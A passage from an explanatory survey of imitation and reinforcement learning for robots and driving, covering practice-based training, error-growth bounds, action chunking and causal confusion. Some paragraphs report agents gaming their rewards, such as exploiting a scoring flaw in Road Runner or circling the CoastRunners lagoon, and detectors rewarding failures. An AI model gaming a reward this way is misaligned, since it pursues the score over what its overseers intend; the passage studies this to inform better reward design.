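The labels in step 5 depend on whether the robot made faster progress than expected. The robot loses one point per step. Suppose the second network predicts 100 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The robot has lost 10 points but is 20 steps closer to finishing, so its advantage is +10. If the later prediction were 95, the advantage would be −5. Actions with an advantage above a set threshold get the written label "Advantage: positive", and the others get "Advantage: negative". The operators' corrections always count as positive.

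When the robot works by itself, the program gives the model the positive label to prompt the kind of action that led to good progress. The model can therefore learn from failed attempts without copying them.

Amin and colleagues tested it on making espresso, assembling boxes and folding laundry. On espresso and the harder laundry task, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations. The robot succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on every task except the harder laundry one. It once made espresso for 13 hours straight. In a separate test of folding a T-shirt with the collar facing up, two rounds of 600 attempts brought its success rate to 97 percent, without any corrections or further demonstrations.

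The extra data alone doesn't explain these gains, because two other reinforcement learning methods did far worse with the same laundry data. But more practice didn't always help right away. The rate of box assembly fell after the first round and doubled only after the second.

Amin and colleagues also explain why they didn't rely on human takeovers alone. Takeovers disrupt the robot's work, even skilled operators give corrections of uneven quality, and corrections don't teach subtle things like speed. Practice can improve such things, but people still had to judge the attempts and reset the scene. The robot also explored very little, mostly trying small random variations on what it already did, so it still depended on a good start.

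### RL-100: from 68 to 100 percent

RL-100, from researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and several other institutions, trained separate policies for eight tasks, including pouring, folding towels and boxes, and two parts of making orange juice. Lei and colleagues started with 804 demonstrations, which took 12.5 hours to record, and used behavior cloning to train a diffusion policy for each task.

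The robots then practised in two stages. In the first, they made 3,965 attempts in batches over about 45 hours, and the program updated the policy between batches. It limited how far each update could change the policy, and used recorded data to check whether a new version was likely to be better. In the second stage, the robots made another 3,037 attempts over about 40 hours, and the program updated the policy on its latest attempts to remove the remaining rare failures. In both stages, the program adjusted every step of noise removal as well as the final action, because all of those steps help produce the movement.

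The better of two cloned policies had an average success rate of 67.8 percent. The first stage of practice raised this to 91.8 percent, and the second to 100 percent. On box folding, the rate rose from 48 to 96 and then to 100 percent. Infobae reported a rise from about 90 to nearly 100 percent, which covers only the second stage and leaves out most of the average gain.

Lei and colleagues report 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, a total that combines two versions of their policy. One version generated its movements in ten steps and succeeded in all 450 of its trials. The other used a single step for speed and succeeded in all 550 of its trials, 250 of which were towel folding. For safety reasons, they did not test the faster version on one of the juicing tasks. Most tasks had 50 trials per version, and a robot that fails 6 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing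 all 50 (0.94⁵⁰).

The results are still very good, and practice also made the robots faster. On a version of the Push-T task, the robot completed 20 successful attempts in the time the expert who recorded the demonstrations took to complete 17. A reward helped the robot improve on the expert, which is much harder to do without one. The robot was less reliable in new conditions, succeeding 90 percent of the time on average across six changes to the tasks. Adding clutter to the Push-T table, one of the six changes, lowered its success rate to 80 percent.

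### The reward problem returns

All these systems need a reward, even though the difficulty of writing one was a major reason for using demonstrations. Choosing a reward can be difficult even in Atari games, which come with a score. Earlier DQN agents counted any reward above 1 as 1, so in the game *Private Eye* they treated a reward of 25,000 points the same as one of 10. Hester and colleagues used logarithms instead, which converted these rewards to about 10.1 and 2.4.

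In *Road Runner*, agents typically reach superhuman scores by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and play very differently from people. DQfD learned from human games with a top score of 20,200, but after 36 million steps it only matched the learner trained without demonstrations, so it may well have learned to exploit the same flaw. Demonstrations can make an agent start out playing like a person, but with enough practice it will tend to play in whatever way earns the most reward.

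One reply is that people don't need to write a full reward if they can recognise success. This is often true for robots. In most of RL-100's tasks, the robot got a reward of 1 when a person pressed a key to report success. But Lei and colleagues also added penalties for slow and jerky movements, and wrote a detailed reward by hand for Push-T. A success label also covers only what somebody checks. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot that makes all the right motions to wash a cup. The cup might still be dirty, so cleanliness needs a separate test.

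An automatic success detector would save people from watching thousands of attempts, but it can make mistakes. Suppose it recognises every success but also approves 2 percent of failures. If a robot succeeds in 1 percent of 10,000 attempts, the detector will reward 100 real successes and 198 failures. If demonstrations first raise the success rate to 70 percent, it will reward 7,000 real successes and only 60 failures. Starting from demonstrations therefore makes a faulty detector much less harmful, but if the detector reliably approves a particular kind of failure, practice can still make that failure more common.

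People can also teach the reward by comparing examples of behaviour. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combined DQfD with a reward learned this way, so the agent could start from human games and use human judgements to improve on them. Silver and Sutton object that such judgements limit what a system can learn, because it can't discover a strategy that the judges fail to appreciate. They would rather reward results, for example by asking people whether a cake tasted good instead of having an expert judge the recipe.

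Silver and Sutton recognise that a single measured result would be a poor goal for a general-purpose system, so they propose a reward that combines several measurements and changes in response to users' feedback. Someone who wants to get fitter might start with a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps, and the system would adjust it if she became unhappy with the results. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* points out that misleading feedback could make the reward worse. Silver and Sutton also say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment" and that agents working independently for long periods will give people fewer chances to step in. Their proposal therefore works only if people notice a problem while they can still correct it.

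The remaining reply is to keep the policy close to the demonstrations, so that it has less opportunity to exploit a bad reward. In CoastRunners, human players almost never circle the lagoon to collect points, so a penalty for unusual behaviour would discourage circling. But a large enough reward would outweigh the penalty. If a cloned policy had a one-in-a-million chance of choosing to circle, the formula above would make circling the more likely choice once it was worth about 14β points more than racing (since ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8).

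A stronger penalty would raise that limit but also make it harder for the agent to learn anything new. Silver and Sutton credit AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, with discovering new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. A penalty based on distance from human play would discourage those strategies as well as circling the lagoon, because it measures only how unusual an action is.

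## How fast do an imitator's errors grow?

People add corrections or a reward to cloning largely because they expect a cloned policy to drift off course during a long task. How much the drift hurts performance depends mostly on what happens after a mistake.

Suppose a van driven by a cloned policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going off course at each step. If it always returns to its course at once, it spends an average of 0.1 steps off course in a 100-step task and 1 step in a 1,000-step task. If it never returns, the chance that it is off course by step t is 1 − 0.999^t. Adding this up over the whole task gives an average of about 4.9 steps off course for 100 steps and 368 for 1,000, so a task ten times longer has about 75 times as many steps off course.

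### Where the quadratic bound comes from

Ross and Bagnell proved the standard worst-case bound in 2010. Let ε be the probability that the imitator's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the states in the demonstrator's own drives. Now imagine the two of them driving the same road in the same traffic. They stay together until the imitator's first mistake, so it makes that mistake in a state the demonstrator also reached, where ε applies. Over T steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most Tε. A drive with no mistake costs the same as the demonstrator's. If each step costs between 0 and 1, a drive with a mistake costs at most T more. Therefore

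cost(imitator) ≤ cost(demonstrator) + T × Tε = cost(demonstrator) + T²ε

One factor of T is the number of steps at which the imitator can make a mistake, and the other is the most steps that a mistake can spoil. For the van's 100-step task, the bound is 10, about twice the actual figure of 4.9, because on average a mistake comes halfway through and spoils only the second half.

Ross and colleagues cite two examples in which the cost really does grow this fast. One, which Kääriäinen published in 2006, concerns a program that predicts a sequence one item at a time and uses its previous prediction as a clue. The expected number of wrong items is

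T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / 4ε + 1/2

If one error makes every later item wrong until a second error cancels it, then with ε = 0.001 the program gets about 4.7 items wrong out of 100 and 284 out of 1,000.

The quadratic rate is accurate when Tε is small and mistakes are lasting and heavily penalized. Once most drives contain a mistake, the total penalty levels off, since it can't exceed T. If the imitator can recover from mistakes, the quadratic bound is far too pessimistic. The uTε bound for corrected learners can be much lower, but it uses the error rate in the states the learner reaches, which cloning never measures.

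### A million demonstrations or a thousand

How small ε gets depends on the number of demonstrations and the number of policies the learner can choose from. Let Π be the set of these policies and |Π| its size. By a standard argument, n demonstrations reduce ε to about log|Π|/n, so the extra cost is about T² log|Π|/n. Longer demonstrations contain more steps, but this doesn't generally reduce ε further, because the steps in one drive depend on each other.

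Suppose T is 1,000 and log|Π| is 10, which means about 22,000 candidate policies. We want to lose at most 1 percent of the maximum, or 10 points out of 1,000. Ignoring constants, this takes a million demonstrations.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that about 1,000 demonstrated drives are enough under certain conditions. The older argument multiplies an estimate of the imitator's error rate per step by T, the number of steps in a drive, because the errors might be spread thinly over many drives. Foster and colleagues instead estimate the share of drives that contain any error.

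Suppose a candidate policy would depart from the demonstrator somewhere in 1 percent of drives. Each demonstration has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, so its chance of surviving 1,000 demonstrations is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If all 22,000 candidates were this bad, we'd expect about one to survive. After 1,500 demonstrations, almost certainly none would remain. The learner is then left with policies that depart from the demonstrator in less than 1 percent of drives. Even if each departure ruins the entire drive, the loss stays below 1 percent of the maximum, however long the drive is.

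Behaviour cloning with the log loss, the sum of −log π(a | s) from earlier sections, already works this way. Adding up logarithms over a drive gives the logarithm of a product, and that product is the probability of getting every action in the drive right. The exact result for a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state is

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ, where R is the largest total reward a drive can earn. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the loss grows linearly with T instead of quadratically. If the only reward is one point for arriving, the loss doesn't grow with T at all. Including the constants, the example takes about 11,000 demonstrations for 95 percent confidence, which is still far below a million.

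Counting wrong actions would also work if the learner matched every recorded action. But if training leaves a small error rate per step, those errors may fall in different drives, and the extra factor of T can return. The log loss is more robust to imperfect training, provided the total loss over each demonstration is close to the lowest possible.

### What the linear result requires

The imitator has to use the same parameters at every step. If it had a separate rule for each of the 1,000 steps, with 22,000 options for each, log|Π| would be 10,000 and the learner would need the million demonstrations again. Interaction can help in that case if mistakes are easy to correct. But Foster and colleagues point out that nearly everyone using imitation learning in practice trains one network for all steps.

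The result also gets weaker if the demonstrator's choices are partly random, because the learner must estimate how often the demonstrator makes each choice. The loss is then roughly T√(log|Π|/n) in the worst case, so the same 1 percent target takes about 100,000 demonstrations. If no single choice changes the final total by more than about a point, the number needed drops back to roughly 1,000.

The most doubtful condition for human demonstrators is that Π contains the demonstrator's policy. If the driver reacts to something the camera missed, like the motorcycle in the blind spot, no policy based on the camera can match the driver exactly. If the best available policy errs on 0.1 percent of steps, more demonstrations can't remove that error, and in the worst case the resulting loss in performance still grows quadratically with the length of the drive. Foster and colleagues give a linear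 guarantee for imperfect policies, but only if the best one stays close to the demonstrator over whole drives, which is a stricter requirement than a low error rate per step.

They also proved that on some problems, asking the demonstrator questions can't improve on the linear rate. Their example has only two states, two actions and two candidate policies, and mistakes are easy to correct. Even so, with n drives to learn from, no method can guarantee a loss that shrinks faster than T/n.

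Interaction can still help for reasons unrelated to the length of the task. In another example from Foster and colleagues, the demonstrator's first move is random in a complicated way and the second is easy to learn. A cloned policy has to learn the complicated first move, but DAgger can get it wrong and learn how the demonstrator would correct it. Foster and colleagues call this example somewhat contrived, but they expect interaction to be useful in practice on some problems.

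### Tests on walking, Atari and brackets

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction by cloning trained networks on tasks of different lengths. They scaled the rewards to keep the expert's total at about 1, so longer tasks should not increase the loss.

In one test, a simulated stick figure had to walk for 50 to 500 steps, and the imitator's loss was about the same at every length. In the Atari shooting game *Beam Rider*, the loss was slightly smaller on longer tasks, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more examples.

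The text experiment used a small version of the language model GPT-2, which received a string of opening and closing brackets and had to close the remaining ones in the right order. Here the loss did grow with the number of brackets it had to write. Foster and colleagues argue that longer strings require a more complicated policy, so log|Π| grows too, and they found that a rough measure of the expert network's complexity increased with length. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the measure is based on the size of the network's weights. The explanation also means that the linear result is less reassuring than it seems when a longer task is also a harder one. In a simple game of steering a car around obstacles, the loss grew slightly.

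All these tests were designed to meet the theory's conditions. The demonstrator and imitator were networks with the same structure, so a perfect copy was always possible. On the walking and car tasks, training with squared error worked about as well as training with the log loss, so the tests don't show that the choice of loss made the difference.

### Paying by the label

Foster and colleagues measure cost in whole demonstrations. A teacher who corrects a learner doesn't have to label a whole drive, though, and Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count each labelled state separately. Their method, STAGGER, is a version of DAgger that asks one question per drive. The learner drives, the program picks one state from the drive at random, the demonstrator says what to do there, and the learner updates its policy before driving again. With N labels, the loss is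 at most about

uT log|Π| / N

where u is again the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards.

In the running example with u = 5, STAGGER would reach the 1 percent target with about 5,000 labels. Cloning would take 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, or a million recorded actions. If a label costs C times as much as a recorded action, STAGGER has the better guarantee when C is well below R/u, which is 200 here. On a cliff road, where u is close to T, STAGGER loses this advantage.

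This is consistent with the earlier result, because neighbouring states in a drive give the learner much the same information and STAGGER avoids having all of them labelled. But STAGGER requires 5,000 drives by an imperfect learner. Li and Zhang don't count these drives against the method, which is reasonable in a simulator but much less so on a road. Labels from people can also be expensive and unreliable, as with the students who labelled videos of a robot arm.

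Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated bodies that had to move for 1,000 steps, with trained networks as the demonstrators. When a label and a recorded action were weighted equally, STAGGER often needed far fewer labels than cloning needed recorded actions to reach a given level of performance. On several tasks, STAGGER did at least as well with half as much data, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks.

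They also built an example in which using both sources of data works much better than using either one alone. A demonstrator walks along the edge of a cliff and sometimes steps onto a safe slope. A wrong move on the edge is fatal, but a wrong move on the slope only leads to a rest area, where the walker stays until it makes the right move. The demonstrator never enters the rest area, so a cloned policy doesn't learn how to leave. A learner that relies only on corrections keeps falling off the cliff before it explores much else. If it starts with enough recordings to handle the edge, it can learn the way out of the rest area from a few questions.

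In a simulation of a similar cliff, the combined method learned much faster than either alternative when it started with 800 recorded actions. It also did best on the four moving bodies when a label cost twice as much as a recorded action, provided it started with a suitable amount of recorded data.

Li and Zhang's guarantees cover demonstrators who choose from a fixed list of actions. As Li and Zhang acknowledge, the guarantees don't cover the experiments, which used simulated bodies with continuous controls.

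### Continuous actions

This restriction matters a great deal. A driver in a video game may press left, right or neither, and an imitator can match that choice exactly. But a real steering wheel can turn to any angle. If the driver turns it 2 degrees and the imitator turns it 2.001, the actions differ, though the difference is harmless by itself.

With enough data, the imitator's average error can become as small as we like, but the imitator will practically never output exactly the right angle. It therefore departs from the demonstrator at some point in 100 percent of drives, however many demonstrations there are. Foster and colleagues' method then guarantees only that the loss is no greater than the maximum possible. Rounding the angles to the nearest degree would make exact matches possible but introduce rounding errors, which can grow in the same way.

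In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that these tiny errors can grow exponentially even in *exponentially stable* systems, where the effect of a push shrinks by some fixed fraction at each step, as when a marble settles in a bowl. Their example systems are stable both when left alone and when the demonstrator controls them. Yet for some of these systems, the imitator's error when it takes control for T steps is at least about 1.05^T times the best achievable error on the demonstrator's data, up to a ceiling. That is a factor of about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

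The result covers every method that learns from demonstrations alone, without trying out actions, including inverse reinforcement learning and reinforcement learning on recorded data. It applies only to simple imitators, meaning those whose actions depend only on the current state, whose average action changes smoothly with the state, and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. An ordinary network trained with squared error fits this description.

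### Two machines with identical demonstrations

The proof uses two systems that the learner can't tell apart. We can see the idea with two machines, each described by two numbers, x and y, which should both stay near zero. At each step the controller chooses two actions, a and b. Putting 0.4 for the one adjustable number in Simchowitz and colleagues' construction gives

Machine 1: next x = 1.4x + 0.6y + a, next y = −0.6x + 0.2y + b

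Machine 2: next x = −0.9x + 0.6y + a, next y = 0.2y + b

If left alone, both machines settle to zero. In Machine 1, x would grow by 40 percent a step without y, but a large x lowers y, which then brings x back down.

In the demonstrations, x is always zero, and both demonstrators choose a = −0.6y and b = 0. Both machines respond in the same way, so the recordings are identical. The demonstrators would act differently if x were not zero.

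A good imitator copies a = −0.6y. This cancels the 0.6y in the first equation, the term that kept x under control in Machine 1, so the imitator now has to control x itself. Suppose it adds kx to its action, for some k that it can't learn from the demonstrations. Each step then multiplies an error in x by 1.4 + k in Machine 1 and by −0.9 + k in Machine 2. The error shrinks only if k is between −2.4 and −0.4 in Machine 1, and between −0.1 and 1.9 in Machine 2, so no value of k works for both.

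The best compromise is k = −0.25, which makes errors grow by 15 percent a step in either machine. An error of 0.001 then becomes about 1.1 after 50 steps. The full proof adds a first step in which the demonstrator follows a complicated curve that no finite number of examples can determine exactly. The imitator's small error on that curve moves x away from zero, and this deviation grows in the steps that follow.

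The imitator could avoid the problem by doing nothing, since both machines are stable when left alone, but then it wouldn't be imitating. If it had information about which machine it was controlling, it could use a suitable k. A policy with memory could also detect that x was growing and try a different k. The smoothness condition matters because a smooth policy must be almost a fixed multiple of x near x = 0.

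In simulations of a system built on this plan, a network trained with squared error controlled the system worse as training went on, even though its error on held-out demonstrations kept falling. Diffusion Policy did better, and improved further when it carried out actions in chunks of four or eight. Completely random actions caused larger errors at first but did better than every learned policy in the long run, because the system kept damping those errors out.

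Simchowitz and colleagues designed this system to be difficult, and the walking figure in Foster and colleagues' tests, which also had continuous controls, showed no such growth. The proof shows that errors can grow exponentially in a system that seems safe, but not how often this happens on real robots. Because it can happen, a low error on recorded data is weak evidence that a robot will behave well.

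The situation is worse if the system is unstable by itself, like a broom balanced on a palm. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can then double at every step, up to a ceiling, so ten steps can multiply them by about 1,000. This holds even if the imitator has memory, randomness and any amount of complexity, because ordinary demonstrations don't contain the information it needs.

### Chunks for stable systems, noise for unstable ones

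The obvious ways to limit error growth are to change how the policy acts or to change the demonstrations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2025) studies one change of each kind.

When the system is stable by itself, the imitator can carry out its actions in chunks. The two machines went wrong because the imitator kept reacting to x in a harmful way. During a chunk it doesn't react, so the system has time to reduce the error. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each time the imitator checks the state, its reaction can multiply the error by up to five, and that the system then shrinks the error by 20 percent per step. An imitator that checks at every step multiplies the error by as much as 4 each time (5 × 0.8). One that checks every eight steps multiplies it by at most 0.84 each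 time (5 × 0.8⁸), so the error dies away.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the error in use is at most a fixed multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however large T is, if the chunks are long enough and come from a policy that would be stable in the learner's model of the system. The chunks can be fairly short, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of quantities such as how sharply the policy reacts. But the robot has to carry out each whole chunk without taking new observations. Predicting eight actions, using the first and then predicting eight more doesn't give this protection.

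This explanation differs from those in the ACT and Diffusion Policy papers, which involved pauses, consistent movements and fewer decisions. Zhang and colleagues tested it on a difficult simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool. The policy had complete state information, so chunks couldn't help by making up for something the camera missed. Carrying out slightly longer chunks still raised the success rate sharply, while the number of actions the policy predicted mattered much less.

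Many robot arms are stable in the required sense because the policy only sets a target position, and a separate fast controller pulls the arm towards it and damps out small disturbances. Such a controller does not protect a walking robot from falling over.

For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues add noise during the demonstrations, as DART does. In the example of the two machines, the learner could tell which one it was facing from a single nudge that moved x to 0.1, because the first demonstrator would respond by adding −0.14 to the action and the second by adding 0.09.

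Unlike DART, Zhang and colleagues' method uses noise of a fixed size in every direction and collects all the data once. This is enough because the system amplifies some disturbances more than others. Noise spreads most in the directions where an imitator's errors would grow most, so the demonstrations contain the most information about those directions.

Some of the demonstrations must be free of noise. On a bend, equal pushes to the left and right may not cancel out, so the disturbed drives can follow a slightly different path on average from the undisturbed ones. An imitator trained only on disturbed drives could have an error that more data would not remove.

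Zhang and colleagues prove that imitation with this mixture can avoid exponential error growth without repeated rounds of correction. On a simulated running robot, strong enough noise did about as well as DAgger and DART. On a simulated humanoid, the noise was more reliable, partly because the early policies that DAgger ran were poor.

The proof assumes that the system and policies are smooth and that the demonstrator can bring the system back after a disturbance. Like DART's theory, it also assumes that the noise doesn't change how the demonstrator behaves.

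The table below gives the error growth under each set of assumptions, ignoring constants. The exponential rates are worst cases and apply only until the error reaches its maximum.

| Setting | Main assumption | Growth | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate actions, error rate ε on demonstrations | A mistake may spoil the rest of the task | Extra cost up to T²ε | Corrections, if the demonstrator can recover cheaply |
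| Separate actions, log loss, n demonstrations | Consistent demonstrator whose policy the learner can represent; same parameters at every step | T log\|Π\| / n | More demonstrations |
| The same, but with a separate rule for each step | log\|Π\| grows in proportion to T | T² / n | Corrections, if mistakes are cheap to fix |
| The same parameters at every step, but a partly random demonstrator | A single choice may decide the outcome | T√(log\|Π\| / n) | More demonstrations |
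| Separate actions, N labelled states | Consistent demonstrator whose policy the learner can represent; one wrong action costs at most u | uT log\|Π\| / N | Ask about single states, ideally after some cloning |
| Continuous actions, system stable by itself | Smooth imitator that reacts at every step | At least 1.05^T times the error on demonstrations | Carry out actions in chunks |
| Continuous actions, system unstable by itself | Any imitator, ordinary demonstrations | At least 2^T times the error on demonstrations | Add noise to some of the demonstrations |

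## Does the imitator learn the demonstrator's reasons or mere correlations?

A policy can predict a driver's actions almost perfectly and still be dangerous, because it may rely on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that records both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained to predict braking can use the light as its cue to brake, even though braking is what turns the light on.

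Suppose the van's driver brakes three times in a one-minute drive of 600 steps, for two seconds each, and the light follows the brake by one step. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on will start and stop one step late each time, so it gets six steps wrong and is 99 percent accurate. But when this policy drives the van, the light is off at the start, so the policy doesn't brake and the light never comes on. A policy that brakes for pedestrians but misclassifies 2 percent of the pictures would be less accurate on the recordings but much safer on the road.

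More recordings of the same kind don't solve this, because the dashboard light follows the brake in all of them. The light stops being a useful clue only when the imitator starts driving. De Haan and colleagues call this *causal misidentification*, also known as *causal confusion*. A typical symptom is that the policy drives worse with more information. In their example, covering the dashboard fixes the problem.

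### Adding a clue that makes things worse

To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained identical networks on demonstrations by programs in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They let only some of the networks see the demonstrator's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number in the corner of the screen.

All the networks predicted unseen demonstrations almost perfectly. When put to use, those with the clue either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or failed completely. In *Pong*, the network with the clue scored lower than the one without it, despite having a lower prediction error.

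The researchers added this clue on purpose, but a car's recent movements can have the same effect. De Haan and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy that could see the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than one that couldn't. But when it drove the car, it covered little more than half the distance the other policy did and had nearly twice as many collisions.

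### Copying the last action

People rarely change what they are doing from one tenth of a second to the next, so the previous action usually predicts the next one well. A driving policy that learns this shortcut will brake late or not at all when a pedestrian steps out. This is often called the copycat problem. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) lists six earlier studies in which policies given past observations did worse than policies given only the current one. Removing past actions from the input doesn't solve the problem, because a network can infer them from a series of images.

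An imitator can learn a misleading correlation even from a single image and a speed reading. Suppose a demonstrator's van waits 30 seconds at a red light, recorded at ten steps per second. It stays still for 299 of the 300 steps and pulls away on the last, so the rule "if stopped, stay stopped" is right 99.7 percent of the time. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found that some cloned cars in the CARLA driving simulator stopped and never started again, which they called the *inertia problem*.

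These failures became more common as the training data grew from two hours to 100, and ten hours gave the best results in most conditions. Careless human driving did not cause them, because the demonstrator was a program with access to the exact position of everything in the simulator. As a partial remedy, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which encourages it to use cues such as traffic lights and free road. In an unfamiliar town with new weather, this raised the success rate from 66 to 90 percent on empty roads and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

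Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), at the self-driving car company Waymo, had more data and real human drivers. In *ChauffeurNet*, they trained a network on about 30 million examples, or 60 days of continuous driving. The network saw a simplified map from above, with the car's recent path drawn as a trail of points. The researchers warn that such a network could learn to stop at a stop sign only when the trail shows the car already slowing down, and so never stop by itself. They therefore removed the trail from half the training examples.

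With this change, the network handled stop signs and red lights, but it failed to recover in all 20 tests where it started off-centre on the approach to a bend. Bansal and colleagues then added synthetic mistakes, as Pomerleau had done for ALVINN, by shifting the recorded car up to half a metre and turning it up to 60 degrees. They also added penalties for hitting things and leaving the road, and ignored the human's driving in a random half of the examples so that the penalties would have more influence. The resulting network recovered in all 20 tests. In another set of tests, it collided with a parked car 10 percent of the time, compared with about half for the earlier versions.

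The model that drove better was worse at predicting what human drivers did in ordinary recordings. Bansal and colleagues also tested whether it used the right cues by removing the stop sign from 20 simulated scenes and other vehicles from 20 more. It responded correctly every time. This test is more direct evidence of which cues the model uses than a success rate is, though it covers only two of them.

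These results are several years old, and recent systems trained on human driving rely more on examples in which the model itself was driving. One 2025 steering policy learned in a simulator built from real drives, and Ren and colleagues' 2026 model learned from human takeovers on the road. People usually take over because continuing as before would be a mistake, so copying the last action is a poor way to predict what they do. Training on takeovers made Ren and colleagues' model more successful in simulated tests, but the results combine all kinds of failure, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain came from using better cues.

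### Unlimited data

The driving studies do not show whether an enormous dataset would solve the problem. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, tested this with simulated robot arms. They wrote programs that move the arms somewhat like human operators do, with varied strategies and occasional mistakes. These programs can produce up to 200,000 demonstration steps a second, so the learner never had to see the same data twice.

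In some tests, giving the policy a history of recent states made it worse at the task, even though it predicted the demonstrations better. Park and Levine think the policy may be copying previous actions, or the added history may simply create more ways for an input to be unfamiliar. They haven't determined which explanation is correct.

Park and Levine also multiplied the position readings by 10 or by 0.1, which changes their scale but not the information they contain. The policies had almost identical prediction errors but very different success rates. Differences between the policies appeared when they compared each policy with the demonstrator in the states that policy itself reached.

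Codevilla and colleagues attributed the harm from extra data, including cars that won't start, to a lack of variety. Another of Park and Levine's results complicates that explanation. They found that training on a larger dataset could give slightly worse results than training on a smaller one, even when both came from the same source, and making the network four times larger didn't help. They don't know why, and the cause may differ in driving, because their demonstrators were programs and their tasks involved handling objects.

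### Testing causes by acting or asking

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to treat every set of inputs as a guess about what the demonstrator responds to. With 30 inputs there are about a billion possible sets (2³⁰), so they train one network to work with any of them, by switching inputs off at random and telling the network which ones are on. They then look for the right set in one of two ways:

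1. To test by acting, the program runs the policy with different sets of inputs, records the total reward for each attempt, and estimates how much each input helps.
2. To test by asking, it finds states where different sets lead to different actions, and asks the demonstrator what to do there.

In the dashboard example, an imitator that tried out its policies would soon learn that it crashes when it relies on the light. It could instead show the driver a pedestrian with the light off and ask what they would do.

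Both tests found the true causes on the two control tasks, and acting took only tens of attempts. In *Pong*, the chosen inputs described the ball and paddles and left out the added number. But asking the demonstrator didn't work on the Atari games, perhaps because agreeing with the demonstrator is only a rough guide to scoring well. The method also needs each input to describe a separate thing, and it did worse when the researchers deliberately mixed the inputs together. They tested it only in fairly simple artificial settings.

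The same experiments let us compare the four views. Supporters of plain copying would collect more varied recordings or remove misleading inputs. Removal works if somebody knows which inputs are misleading. Supporters of corrections would use DAgger, which puts the learner in states where the light is off and the driver says to brake. DAgger needed hundreds of answers on one control task and tens of thousands on the other, far more than targeted questioning did. GAIL, the game against a classifier, matched the best results on one control task after about 1,500 attempts but did no better than chance on the Atari games. Testing by acting gave the best final scores overall, but it needs at least one reward for each whole attempt.

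Other methods need neither the reward nor the questions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targets only the previous action, so it can work from recordings alone. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues vary the state in which a task begins and use the results to decide which inputs to hide. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this never hides a real cause, and they test the method on two simple control systems.

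### When the demonstrator knows something the learner can't see

Sometimes the cue the expert relies on is missing from the learner's inputs. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. The learner sees which box the expert opens and what is inside, but not how the expert knew.

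In the learner's data, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds a prize. A model that matches this pattern predicts the expert perfectly. But when the learner plays by itself and randomly picks box 1, its model predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half. It does so because the prize was there whenever the expert picked box 1. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*, because the learner has treated its own guess as evidence of where the prize is.

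A learner that mistakenly counts its own choice as evidence can stick with that choice despite evidence against it. Suppose the expert is right 90 percent of the time, and the learner has picked box 1 but not yet opened it. The learner then gets a hint, which is right 80 percent of the time, that the prize is in box 2. If it counts its own choice as evidence, the odds for box 1 start at 9 to 1. The hint divides them by 4, which leaves 9 to 4, or a 69 percent chance, so the learner sticks with box 1. If it ignores its own choice, the odds start at 1 to 1 and end at 1 to 4, or a 20 percent chance, so it should switch.

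In symbols, with θ for the prize's location, a for the choice and o for the hint, the two calculations are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

"do(a)" means that the learner set the action itself, so the action carries no information about θ. It can still learn from the action's results. Using the second formula requires knowing that the expert's knowledge came before the choice, which the recorded actions and results alone don't show. The problem disappears if the learner can observe enough to determine θ before it acts.

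*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a condition under which ordinary cloning is enough despite hidden information. Roughly, given the learner's inputs, the demonstrator's choice must be related to the outcome only through the effects of that choice. The boxes example fails this condition because the expert's choice also reveals where the prize already was.

When the condition fails, an engineer can add the missing input, let the learner gather evidence and be corrected, or limit the demonstrator to what the learner can see, as Zhong and colleagues did with their simulated driver. A reward would also help here, since the learner would soon find out from the frogs that its guesses are often wrong.

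### A noisy measurement of the missing cause

The learner often has a poor measurement of what the demonstrator knew. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) studies this case when only recordings are available.

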